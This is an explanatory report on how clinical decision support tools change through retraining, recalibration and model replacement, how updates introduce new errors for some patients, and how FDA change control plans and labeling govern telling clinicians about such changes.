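# Training clinicians to use decision support that changes over time

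## How decision support tools change while in use

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice, such as a risk score, an alert, an image reading or a suggested diagnosis. Clinicians typically learn a tool when their hospital introduces it, but the tool then changes while they are using it. For example, the maker may retrain it on data from newer patients, or a hospital committee may change the score that triggers an alarm. An update is any change to a deployed tool that can alter its output for the same patient. What a clinician needs to learn after an update depends on what the tool does and which part of it changed.

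### What the tools do

A hospital risk alert runs in the background of the electronic health record. It uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and history to estimate the probability of a condition such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), and pages a nurse or doctor when the estimate gets high. An image reader analyzes a scan or an X-ray. In breast screening, it marks suspicious areas on the mammogram and may recommend recalling the woman for more tests. A language-model assistant runs on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The clinician types a question or lets the assistant draw on the patient's notes, and the assistant replies with free text such as a list of possible diagnoses.

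Risk alerts and image readers mostly share a design. A model produces a score, and the tool raises an alert or recommends action when the score is above a threshold. Suppose 1,000 patients are on the wards and 50 have sepsis. The figures below are invented, and both columns come from the same model.

| | Alert at 10% risk | Alert at 6% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis who trigger an alert | 40 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
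| Patients without sepsis who trigger an alert | 95 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% (40 of 135) | 19% (45 of 235) |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It is the closest of the three to a nurse's experience of the alert because it measures how often a page is right. Lowering the threshold in this example finds five more patients with sepsis and adds 95 false alarms.

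Calibration is a separate property that describes how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated tool, about 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. A tool can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated. If every estimate is double the true rate, the patients at highest risk still rank first, but only about 10% of those with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

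A language-model assistant often shows no score. It can still miss diagnoses or suggest wrong ones, so the same ideas apply, but clinicians may have no threshold to look up and no single number to compare before and after an update.

### Why tools change

Dataset shift is the reason for change that the technical literature discusses most. It is a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data the model now receives, and it can make the model less accurate. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, traces it to changes in technology, populations and behavior. For example, a hospital may replace its record system, so that the same information arrives in a different format. Wealthier residents may move into a poor district and bring a different mix of disease. After a celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, clinics may see many more people who worry that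 they have it too.

An expert group at the UK medicines regulator sorted the causes statistically. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, use the word "drift". Write X for the inputs and y for the outcome that the tool predicts:

- The distribution of the inputs, P(X), can change. In one breast-screening case a software update to the mammography equipment altered the images, and the recall rate tripled although nobody had touched the AI model.
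- The frequency or the labeling of the outcome, P(y), can change. Pneumonia became far more common in the COVID-19 pandemic, and hospitals do not all define sepsis in the same way.
- The link between the two, P(y|X), meaning the probability of the outcome given the inputs, can change. After a vaccination program, for instance, the same infection carries a different risk of death.

In practice these kinds of change occur together. A sepsis alert that works will prompt earlier treatment, which changes the patients' physiology, the tests that doctors order and how both relate to the outcome. A successful alert can therefore make the data it depends on less reliable. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift, such as from an aging population, takes five to ten years, while abrupt drift, such as from a new guideline, takes days or weeks. The pandemic was an abrupt change, and *Automated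 Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that one widely used sepsis alert went out of service because the patients had changed. Moving a tool to a new hospital can have the same effect as years of use at one hospital, so *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* separates temporal drift from "setting drift".

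Many updates happen for reasons other than a failing model. Tools have to be updated when new evidence arrives or a professional society revises its diagnostic criteria. Vendors also release new versions on their own commercial schedules. Some makers want their tool to work better for a group of patients underrepresented in the early data. Alexander Chan of Beacon Biosignals, which makes sleep-monitoring devices, gave the trade publication MedTech Dive that reason for retraining, along with the need to keep up with changes in clinical practice.

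### Kinds of change

A decision support tool can be updated in at least six ways, which differ in how much of a clinician's experience with the old version remains useful.

Retraining fits the model again, on new data or on old and new data together. The inputs and the screen may look the same, but the weight the model gives each input can shift, which can change the order in which patients are ranked. Hatherley notes that even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

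Recalibration is gentler. It leaves the model's view of who is sicker than whom alone and corrects the size of the risks. *Learning from drops*, a paper on cancer blood tests, describes the usual two steps, which for a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome amount to one line of arithmetic:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Changing only *a* raises or lowers everyone's risk to fit a new overall rate. Changing *b* as well widens or narrows the spread between low and high risks. For example, a patient whose old risk was 20% had odds of 0.25. If the odds of the outcome have halved across the hospital, recalibration gives that patient odds of 0.125, or a risk of about 11%. The order of the patients stays the same as long as *b* is positive, but a patient can still drop below the alert threshold if nobody adjusts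 the threshold to match.

A new threshold changes how the tool uses the model's scores, but not the model or the scores themselves, as in the table above. Rotalinti and colleagues list this as a form of drift, which is slightly odd because it is a deliberate decision rather than a change in the patients. They are surely right that it can affect performance greatly. It is also the easiest change to explain to users, because one sentence can describe it fully.

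Some updates let a model use new inputs. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, cite QRISK, a British score for cardiovascular disease risk, whose developers added predictors when they updated QRISK2 to QRISK3. For a tool that reads medical images, the new input may be the same kind of image from another manufacturer's scanner. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists compatibility with new devices among the changes that makers may plan for, along with retraining, a changed model architecture and the addition of a new patient group.

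Many decision support tools, such as drug-interaction warnings, follow explicit if-then rules that people edit. When a guideline lowers the blood-sugar level that defines diabetes, someone changes that number in the rule. A reader can compare the old and new rules to see how the tool's behavior changed, which isn't possible with a retrained model.

A tool's underlying model can be replaced with a new one. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* warns that a rebuilt risk score may use different predictors and confuse people who knew the original. Users of a language-model assistant may not notice the change, because the text box stays the same when the vendor moves to a newer model. There is little official advice on this kind of change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, issued a discussion paper on generative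 AI devices in 2026. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the discussion paper suggests that makers could repeat benchmark tests on a modified device.

Any of these changes can reach every hospital at once or only some of them. In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) call these global and local changes. Local changes can mislead doctors who work at two sites, because the product has the same name at both but can give different answers for identical patients.

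### Three ways of scheduling updates

Hatherley, drawing on Jenkins and colleagues, distinguishes three ways of updating a tool. Under conventional updating, nobody monitors the tool systematically. A user complains or an occasional audit finds a problem, someone gathers data, and a new version follows when time and money allow. EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, went about 13 years between its first and second versions. Dynamic updating adds continuous monitoring of performance, so that problems show up early, but each update is still a separate operation with its own data collection. Under continuous updating, new patient data routinely feed back into the model, to improve it as well as to maintain it. The terms are not settled, and Jenkins and colleagues use "dynamic" for a model that adapts as each new patient's data arrive, which is nearer to what Hatherley calls continuous.

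Few authorized devices seem to update continuously, although people tend to picture this when they hear that a tool "learns" or "updates itself". Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that the FDA had authorized over 1,500 AI devices by June 2026. They describe marketed devices as generally locked, meaning that the model stays fixed until the maker releases a new version after controlled validation. China forbids adaptive learning in devices in use, as *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains. In the European Union, the cost of a new assessment often leads makers to sell a static model, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

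US rules allow for automatic changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that need human review. In a change control plan, the maker lists future modifications for the FDA to approve in advance. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). There seems to be no published count of devices that update automatically, but 5.4% is a rough upper limit, because a device without a plan would generally need a new submission before each significant change.

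Even with a plan, updates can arrive as ordinary releases. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, retrained it under such a plan, tested it on patients kept out of the training data, and held it to the original's sensitivity and specificity targets. Such releases make training easier to plan because each has a date that a hospital can prepare for. The figures above leave out some tools, however. Not all decision support counts as a medical device, and a hospital that runs its own model may change it on a schedule that no regulator records.

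### When the score moves but the tool has not

A sepsis score that climbs from 4% to 12% overnight usually means that the patient is getting worse. The model is the same and only its inputs have changed, as intended. Jenkins and colleagues explicitly distinguish a model that changes over calendar time from a prediction that changes as new data on the same person come in. If identical patient data gave 4% on Monday and give 12% on Tuesday, the model has been updated.

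The test is hard to apply at the bedside because the clinician sees only the number. If a new version goes live on the night a patient deteriorates, both the update and the deterioration contribute to the jump in that number. Some cases also look like an update but are not, such as the mammography software that tripled recalls. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a change in the mix of patients can alter how many cross the threshold even if the model stays the same. A language-model assistant may also word its answer differently, or reorder its list of diagnoses, when asked the same question twice in a minute, so one changed answer is weak evidence that the vendor has changed anything.

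### How clinicians come to rely on a tool

Clinicians who use a tool repeatedly build a mental model of when it is right and when it is wrong. A radiologist may learn that an image-reading tool keeps marking old surgical scars, and start to dismiss those marks. This is sensible as long as the tool keeps making the same mistake. Few users write such knowledge down, and an update can make it wrong without any visible sign.

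Automation bias means relying on automated advice instead of checking for oneself, which leads to errors when the advice is wrong or missing. Following wrong advice is a commission error. Rotalinti and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which software that analyzes speech for early signs of Alzheimer's disease misclassifies people with unfamiliar accents, and some doctors accept the result even though standard memory tests contradict it. An omission error is a failure to act because the tool gave no prompt, as when a nurse sees that a patient is gray and breathless but waits because there has been no sepsis alert. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice. For example, a radiologist may have been right to dismiss an older version's marks near scars, but is under-relying on the new version if they keep doing so out of habit after retraining has fixed the problem.

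Training therefore has to match clinicians' reliance on a tool to what its current version does well and badly, rather than simply raise or lower their trust in it.

### What a competence requirement is

A competence requirement is a rule that someone must have certain knowledge or skill, and sometimes must prove it, before or while using a tool. Several kinds of authority can set one. A legislature can write a duty into law, usually in general terms, and often places it on the organization that deploys the tool rather than on the individual doctor. A device regulator mostly acts through the manufacturer. Under US law, for example, the FDA may require a change control plan to include labeling for safe use as the device changes. An employer can set far more specific requirements and refuse a login to anyone who has not finished a course. A professional body can add a skill to its curriculum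 or examinations, which apply to clinicians even when they change jobs but rarely mention a particular product.

A hospital may require only one course, when a doctor first gets access to a tool, or it may add refresher training at set intervals or when the tool changes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* cautions that evidence for one version of a model does not automatically support a modified one. Likewise, a certificate from a course that taught habits suited to a retired version does not automatically show that a doctor is prepared to use the current one.

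## What an update does to the advice for individual patients

A new version of a tool can be more accurate than the old one and still give worse advice for some patients. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, illustrate this with an imaginary tool that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. A doctor uses it to decide who should join a costly support program. The tool is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes new errors on elderly patients. Unaware of these errors, the doctor may make the wrong decision for some of those patients.

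### The compatibility score

The same researchers proposed a measure of this problem in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, and a score of 0 means the new version is wrong in every case the old one got right.

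Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no recommendation for each of 1,000 patients, and the old version is right for 800 of them and the new version for 850.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Old version wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new version is still right for 720 of the 800 patients the old version got right, so the compatibility score is 0.90. The update introduced 80 new errors and corrected 130 old ones. With only two possible answers, each of these is a flip, meaning that the recommendation changed although the patient's data did not. So 210 patients get a different recommendation, and the net gain is 50 right answers. More than half of the new version's 150 errors are for patients the old version got right, where an experienced user would least expect them.

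To calculate the score, someone has to run both versions on the same patients and compare the answers one by one, because the accuracy of each version is not enough to determine it. Accuracy can rise from 80% to 85% with no new errors, or with as many as 150, which would give a score of 0.81.

Published rates also differ in what they count. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses a "negative flip rate", which is one minus the compatibility score, or 10% in this example. Counting flips in both directions among all patients would give a rate of 21% for the same update.

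The score gives a missed case of sepsis the same weight as a false alarm. It does not count the errors an update corrects, so an update that changes nothing gets a perfect score. It also leaves out the reasons a tool displays for its advice, which can change even when the advice stays the same. *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm* (2026) describes a separate measure for explanations and an alternative score based on wrong predictions instead of right ones.

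### Where new errors come from

Ordinary training compares a model's predictions with the true outcomes, not with the old version's predictions, so two versions can be about equally accurate but wrong about different patients.

Bansal and colleagues tested how often this happens by training one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaging the results over 500 runs. They judged the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). In predicting death in hospital, a simple statistical model improved from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. A small neural network improved more, from 0.71 to 0.84, and had a compatibility score of 0.76. A large gain in AUROC therefore does not guarantee compatibility. However, these figures are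 a poor guide to how low the compatibility score would fall in practice, because a model trained on 200 examples is much cruder than anything a hospital is likely to use.

Retraining for one group of patients can also make a tool worse for another. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested models that detect a collapsed lung on X-rays. AUROC fell by as much as 0.18 at new sites. Retraining on a new site's own images raised it there by up to 0.23, but performance at the original site dropped significantly. A maker that sends the same retrained model to every customer could therefore improve performance at the newest hospital while worsening it at the first.

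Saito, Nihei and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Predictive Model for Cisplatin-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, revised a score that estimates the risk of kidney injury from the cancer drug cisplatin. The original score used age, dose, blood pressure and the level of albumin, a blood protein. The update added three points for patients who did not receive magnesium, which helps protect the kidneys. In the records of 1,785 patients at a Japanese hospital, this raised AUROC from 0.621 to 0.695. But of the 205 patients who developed kidney injury, the new score moved 55 to a lower risk class and only 46 to a higher one. The gain in classification came from patients who did not develop kidney injury, because the old score had overestimated risk at this hospital. Doctors using the risk classes to decide whom to monitor closely would have had worse advice for those 55 patients.

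Language models show the same pattern, although the evidence comes from general tests, not clinical ones. Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions in six pairs of small, openly available models. One model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor named the howler monkey. On one programming test, the old versions solved 121 to 296 problems, depending on the pair, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of these. Random variation in wording cannot explain the changes, because the models always chose the most probable next word. Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer, but no single sign worked best across all tasks and updates.

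Reversing an update can cause new errors too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 turned 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments into wrong ones, and moving back did the same to 21.8% of the newer model's. If a hospital returns to the previous version after a bad update, users who have adapted to the new version would therefore face another set of changes. The rates depended heavily on the wording of the model's instructions, so a vendor's general figures may not apply to a particular hospital's assistant.

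### Penalizing new errors during retraining

Developers can make an update more compatible by changing what they ask the training process to minimize. Training normally minimizes a "loss", a number that grows as predictions get further from the truth. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

Dissonance equals the ordinary loss for a patient whom the old version got right, and zero for any other patient. The developer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

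If the new model gives a 30% risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome, the ordinary loss is −ln(0.3), or about 1.2. The loss stays at 1.2 if the old version was also wrong about this patient, but it doubles to 2.4 if the old version was right and λ is 1. The penalty therefore gives extra weight in training to patients whose outcomes the old version predicted correctly.

That extra weight can worsen the new model's performance, because training puts relatively less emphasis on fixing the old version's mistakes. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, the first increases in compatibility reduced performance only slightly, but further increases made the model noticeably worse. They also found that training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities worked less well, because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

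*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that new errors are especially likely when an update teaches a tool to recognize more conditions, as when an X-ray reader gains a new diagnosis. It also notes that one way of protecting the old conditions can make the model worse at learning the new ones.

No single value of λ is right for every tool. A high value makes most sense when clinicians know the old version well and new errors would be dangerous. The case for a penalty also depends on how people respond to new errors. Direct evidence on this is limited to experiments such as Bansal and colleagues' own, in which people playing an online game did worse after a more accurate but incompatible update. If the patient population has changed, some of the old version's behavior is no longer worth keeping, and a necessary correction may result in a low compatibility score.

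### Compatibility for risk scores

The compatibility score needs a threshold, because a predicted risk of 14% can be counted as right or wrong only after a threshold turns it into a yes-or-no prediction. But many clinicians use risk scores without a fixed threshold. For example, an emergency department may see the highest-risk patients first, and two surgeons may accept different levels of risk for the same operation. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) gives an example in which both versions rank every patient perfectly, yet the compatibility score can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending only on where the developer puts the new threshold.

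Their alternative compares pairs of patients. Each pair contains one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, and a model orders the pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher risk:

rank-based compatibility = pairs both versions order correctly ÷ pairs the old version orders correctly

In their illustration, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old version orders 26 pairs correctly and the new version orders 28 correctly, including 25 of the original 26. The update therefore corrects three pairs and introduces an error in one. Rank-based compatibility is the share of the old version's correctly ordered pairs that the new version also orders correctly, which here is 25 ÷ 26, or 0.96.

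AUROC is the share of all such pairs that a model orders correctly, so the AUROCs of the two versions limit how low rank-based compatibility can go. If the new version is at least as good as the old one, the minimum is:

(old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) ÷ old AUROC

For an update that raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80, the lowest possible value is 0.73. A reported value of 0.75 would be close to that minimum, although it may sound respectable.

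Ötles and colleagues also built a penalty for newly misordered pairs and tested it on the records of 8,577 intensive care patients, with death in hospital as the outcome. They repeated the experiment 40 times with different random splits of the data. With equal weight on accuracy and compatibility, the penalty raised rank-based compatibility from 0.947 to 0.966, which means the update misordered 3.4% of the pairs the original model had ordered correctly, down from 5.3%. The drop in AUROC of 0.009 was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval included a loss of up to 0.030.

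They suggest the original compatibility score for tools that send an alert at a fixed threshold, such as many sepsis alarms, and the rank-based version for tools that help staff prioritize patients. This division is reasonable, but they did not ask clinicians which changes they notice or mind. Nobody yet knows how high either measure must be for an update to go unnoticed on a ward.

### Which patients get the flips

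Flips may be concentrated in certain groups of patients, which an average would not show. Two studies from 2026 examined this by simulating updates on stored patient records. Neither observed clinicians, so they show how the advice changed but not what doctors or nurses would have done with it.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used four US datasets covering 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicted which weeks would be high-risk, meaning weeks with more than three episodes in which blood sugar stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours. They divided each dataset into six batches in order of time and compared four strategies:

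- retraining from scratch on all past data
- retraining on the latest batch only
- retraining on a random sample of past data, about the size of one batch
- leaving the first model unchanged

Retraining on all past data or on a random sample gave average AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.65. Retraining on only the latest batch did no better than leaving the model unchanged, and both gave 0.59 to 0.62. Using all past data also gave the most stable predictions. When the researchers repeatedly retrained models on resampled data, the models that used all past data disagreed least about individual patients.

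Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. Bilionis and colleagues counted a patient's predictions as unstable if more than 20% of them flipped during the retraining. Patients from lower-income households had unstable predictions more often than those from higher-income ones (5.4% against 3.6%). The gap between older and younger patients was wider (4.2% against 1.3%). Unstable predictions were also slightly more common among girls than boys (5.2% against 4.2%) and among patients whose caregivers had less education (5.1% against 4.4%).

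The study gives less clear evidence on whether some retraining strategies are fairer than others. Its averages do not fully support the claim by Bilionis and colleagues that using only the latest batch of data consistently widened the gaps between groups. In the share of high-risk weeks that the model detected, that strategy had the largest gap between age groups, at 17 percentage points, but the smallest gap between the sexes, at 13 points compared with 16 to 21 for the other strategies.

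They also compared candidate models that performed almost equally well at the same stage of retraining. These models typically disagreed on 20% to 32% of predictions, far more than the share that flipped from one version to the next. A developer's choice among them may therefore determine the advice for many patients more or less arbitrarily. However, an AUROC of 0.65 is weak, and better models might disagree less.

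One possible remedy is for the tool to withhold predictions for patients who differ too much from those in its training data. In this study, doing so generally made the remaining predictions more stable, but 8.4% of patients from lower-income households lost more than a tenth of their weekly predictions, compared with 5.3% of patients from higher-income households.

### When only some patients have the new data

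Adding an input to a model can change the advice even for patients who have no data for that input. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, using 78,475 visits to the emergency department of a US academic medical center. The original model used vital signs and the information staff collect on arrival to predict, three hours after a patient arrived, whether the hospital would admit them. By then, 83% of patients had laboratory results.

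The researchers trained two replacement models on the same newer data. One kept the old inputs, as in ordinary retraining. The other also received the laboratory results, along with a marker showing whether the patient had any. Ordinary retraining by itself changes the advice for some patients, so the difference between the two models shows the effect of adding the new inputs.

The laboratory results clearly improved performance by the usual measures, raising AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. Siddappa and colleagues then had each model flag the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. The last column of the table shows a fix they tested, which uses separate thresholds for patients with and without laboratory results.

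| | Ordinary retraining | Laboratory results added | Laboratory results added, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted patients without laboratory results who were flagged | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| Admitted patients with laboratory results who were flagged | 37.5% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| All admitted patients who were flagged | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Positive predictive value | 80.2% | 85.8% | 85.0% |

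Each test set contained about 889 admitted patients without laboratory results. The model retrained in the ordinary way flagged about 167 of them, and the model that used laboratory results flagged about 38. For each untested patient the second model stopped flagging, it flagged about three more admitted patients who had results. Even ordinary retraining did little for the untested patients, since the retrained model flagged about 19% of them and a list drawn at random would have included about 20%.

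Much of the loss came from the model learning that patients without laboratory results are less likely to need admission, because doctors tend to order tests for patients who look ill. Adding the marker alone reduced the share of untested admitted patients on the list to 9.6%, and adding the laboratory values alone reduced it to 11.6%. The values can have this effect because they carry some of the same information as the older inputs, so the model gives those inputs less weight. For example, the weight on age fell from 0.55 to 0.41, even for patients who had no laboratory results to make up for the reduction.

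The new scores for untested patients were better calibrated. The hospital admitted 22.7% of these patients, while the model with ordinary retraining predicted 33.9% and the model with laboratory results predicted 26.7%. A hospital that checked only calibration and overall accuracy would have approved this update.

Compatibility measures could have missed the problem too. In one test, the researchers kept the original model fixed and added only a term for laboratory results, which left the order of the untested patients unchanged. The list still included only 7.3% of the untested patients whom the hospital admitted, because tested patients had moved ahead of them. Ötles and colleagues' penalty raised the share to 11.3%, and using the old model's scores for untested patients raised it to 13.9%.

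Separate thresholds worked much better, as the table shows, although the same score can then trigger an alert for one patient and not for another. The results were similar at a second hospital, where Siddappa and colleagues wrote down their predictions before training any models. In 100,000 visits there, the list included 22.6% of untested admitted patients after ordinary retraining, 4.9% after the update with laboratory results, and 22.4% with separate thresholds.

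These are missed alerts in a simulation, and the study did not measure harm to patients. Doctors also partly decide who is admitted, and they may order blood tests because they already plan to admit someone. The model is then partly predicting their intentions. This is less of a problem for an earlier test at the first hospital, where the outcome was intensive care or death. That test used a list of the top 5%. The share of untested, critically ill patients who were on the list fell from 30.7% to 22.7%, and separate thresholds brought it back up to 27.8%. This loss was smaller, and it was also less certain because each test set contained only about 24 such patients.

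In the admission test at the first hospital, the share of untested patients on the list fell in every group by race, age, sex and insurance. Among Black patients it fell from 14.2% to 3.9%, and using separate thresholds for each group brought it back only to 11.7%. Separate thresholds also require someone to decide how many alerts each group should get. Siddappa and colleagues used the same shares as under ordinary retraining, which they acknowledge would preserve any existing unfairness.

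## How clinicians find out that a tool has changed

An emergency nurse could easily miss the kind of change that Siddappa and colleagues simulated, because the high-risk list stays as long as before and is right more often. Patients without blood tests mostly disappear from the list, but the nurse would probably learn this only if someone explained it.

Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a tool's behavior. Suppose a doctor enters identical findings for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. A doctor who knows about the update can look into the difference, but one who doesn't may blame a typing error or some detail of the patient's history.

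News of an update has to get from the maker to the hospital, and then to the people who use the tool. The first step is better documented because the FDA reviews some makers' plans for future updates.

### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission to the FDA. Makers handle smaller changes under their own quality systems, whether or not they have a plan. In the webinar FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), agency staff explained that plans are optional. A maker can instead submit each significant change for review.

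The details below follow the December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance on these plans. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarizes the August 2025 version and matches the earlier text on the three parts of a plan, the kinds of update a plan can cover and the main advice on labeling.

The FDA illustrates the process with an imaginary intensive care monitor. The software reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms.

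The maker starts with a *description of modifications*, which lists each planned change and the reason for it. For the monitor, the maker would state how far false alarms should fall and how much sensitivity, if any, it may lose. The description should also cover:

- whether the change will be automatic or involve people
- whether the change will be global or local, and what would justify a separate version for one hospital or patient
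- how often updates will come, which can range from once a year or less to continuously

The FDA recommends that changes be few, specific and testable by the maker. For automatic updates, it suggests limiting how far the tool may change. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

A *modification protocol* then describes how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components. Data management covers how the maker will collect new data and keep test data away from the developers. Retraining practices specify which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining. Performance evaluation sets the targets that a new version must meet and compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. Update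 procedures cover installation, communication with users, new labeling and monitoring after release, and may include criteria for returning to the previous version.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients. The maker compares the device with each change against the unchanged device, then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. The combined effect matters to clinicians because several small updates can produce a tool quite unlike the one they first learned.

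If the retrained monitor meets its targets, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. In the FDA's example, the maker then updates the labeling and informs users. The agency also describes a retrained model that can predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan did not include it. A nurse would have to read the alarm differently, since it could now mean that a patient may soon become unstable.

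An update can follow its plan exactly and still miss patients whom the old version would have caught. The FDA's example allows sensitivity to fall slightly, within a margin set in advance. If the original monitor detects 90% of episodes and the margin allows the new one to detect 89%, the new version could miss ten more episodes in every 1,000.

A list of questions for makers is the closest the FDA comes to addressing flips. One is whether the maker will run earlier patients' data through the updated model and tell users about any clinically important differences in the results. That would be much more useful to doctors than a new sensitivity figure, but the FDA offers the questions only as examples of what a protocol might cover.

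### What the FDA recommends telling users

Much of the FDA's advice concerns labeling, which for a medical device includes the instructions for use as well as the label. Before any update, the labeling should explain that the device uses machine learning and has an authorized plan. It should also warn that users may need to install updates, which can change the device's performance, inputs or use.

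After an update, the FDA recommends adding:

- a description of what changed
- a summary of the device's current performance
- the relevant data and evidence behind the change
- how the maker carried out the change
- how users will learn about changes, for example through new instructions or a version history

The labeling should describe the version the user has, including any changes specific to that site. The FDA advises against describing updates the maker has not yet released in that version, because this could mislead users. A maker with different versions at two hospitals would therefore need to give each hospital different information.

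Some of the ideas that could help clinicians most appear only among the example questions, such as whether users will see version information when they review the tool's output, whether they can read the new labeling before an update, and whether they can decline the update. A version number beside a risk score would at least let a doctor notice that Tuesday's score came from a different model than Monday's.

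The guidance mentions user training only briefly. The FDA recommends that the modification protocol identify plans for communication "and/or training" as appropriate, and that the update procedures provide updated training if the change calls for it. The passages on update procedures do not specify what the training should teach, who should give it or how to check that it worked. A maker could reasonably conclude that a release note is enough. Brown and Szewczyk's summary of the August 2025 version covers communication with users but does not mention training.

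None of this advice is binding. But a manufacturer with an authorized plan must follow it or risk legal action, so a commitment to notify or train users is more binding once it is in the plan. By law, the FDA can require a plan to include labeling, as well as notification if the device does not work as intended after a change. The guidance is addressed to manufacturers, so it does not specify who in a hospital should tell clinicians about a change.

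### How many tools have plans, and what makers disclose

Few AI devices have a plan at all. Dabek and colleagues, who found only 43 plans among 794 devices, also checked what makers had disclosed about them, and Eglovitch reports the results:

| Element of the plan | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
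| Impact assessment | 72% |

Of the makers with a notification plan, 70% intended to change the labeling or instructions for use. Fewer planned a notice in the tool's interface (33%), direct contact with users (30%) or published release notes (18%). Just over half (55%) planned to use two or more methods.

Changing the instructions is probably the weakest of these methods when used alone, because a radiologist who has used a tool for two years has little reason to open the manual again. An on-screen notice is more likely to reach the person making the decision. Based on these percentages, only about 11 of the 794 devices had a documented plan for an on-screen notice. The true number could be higher, because public documents may leave out details that the FDA has seen, and a maker without a change control plan can still put a notice on the screen.

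Radiology has adopted predetermined change control plans faster than other specialties, but its public record is also incomplete. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* used FDA data through April 2026 to examine 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. The reviewers scored each device's public documentation against the FDA's guidance on a scale of 0 to 8. The average was 5, and scores covered the full range. No public summary described continuous monitoring of performance or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. For nine devices, the FDA's database and the device's own summary disagreed, and the reviewers had to resolve the differences by hand. A hospital checking whether one of its tools might change could find the same kind of conflict.

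### Between the maker and the ward

Both studies examined documents, so they show what makers planned or disclosed, but not how many clinicians received, read or understood a notice.

News of a change can fail to reach clinicians at several points. The maker may send a letter to the department that bought the software, or to the technicians who maintain it. The recipients may check that the new version runs properly and have no reason to think doctors need to hear about a retrained model. If they do send an email, it may miss agency nurses, doctors who rotate between hospitals and anyone on leave that week.

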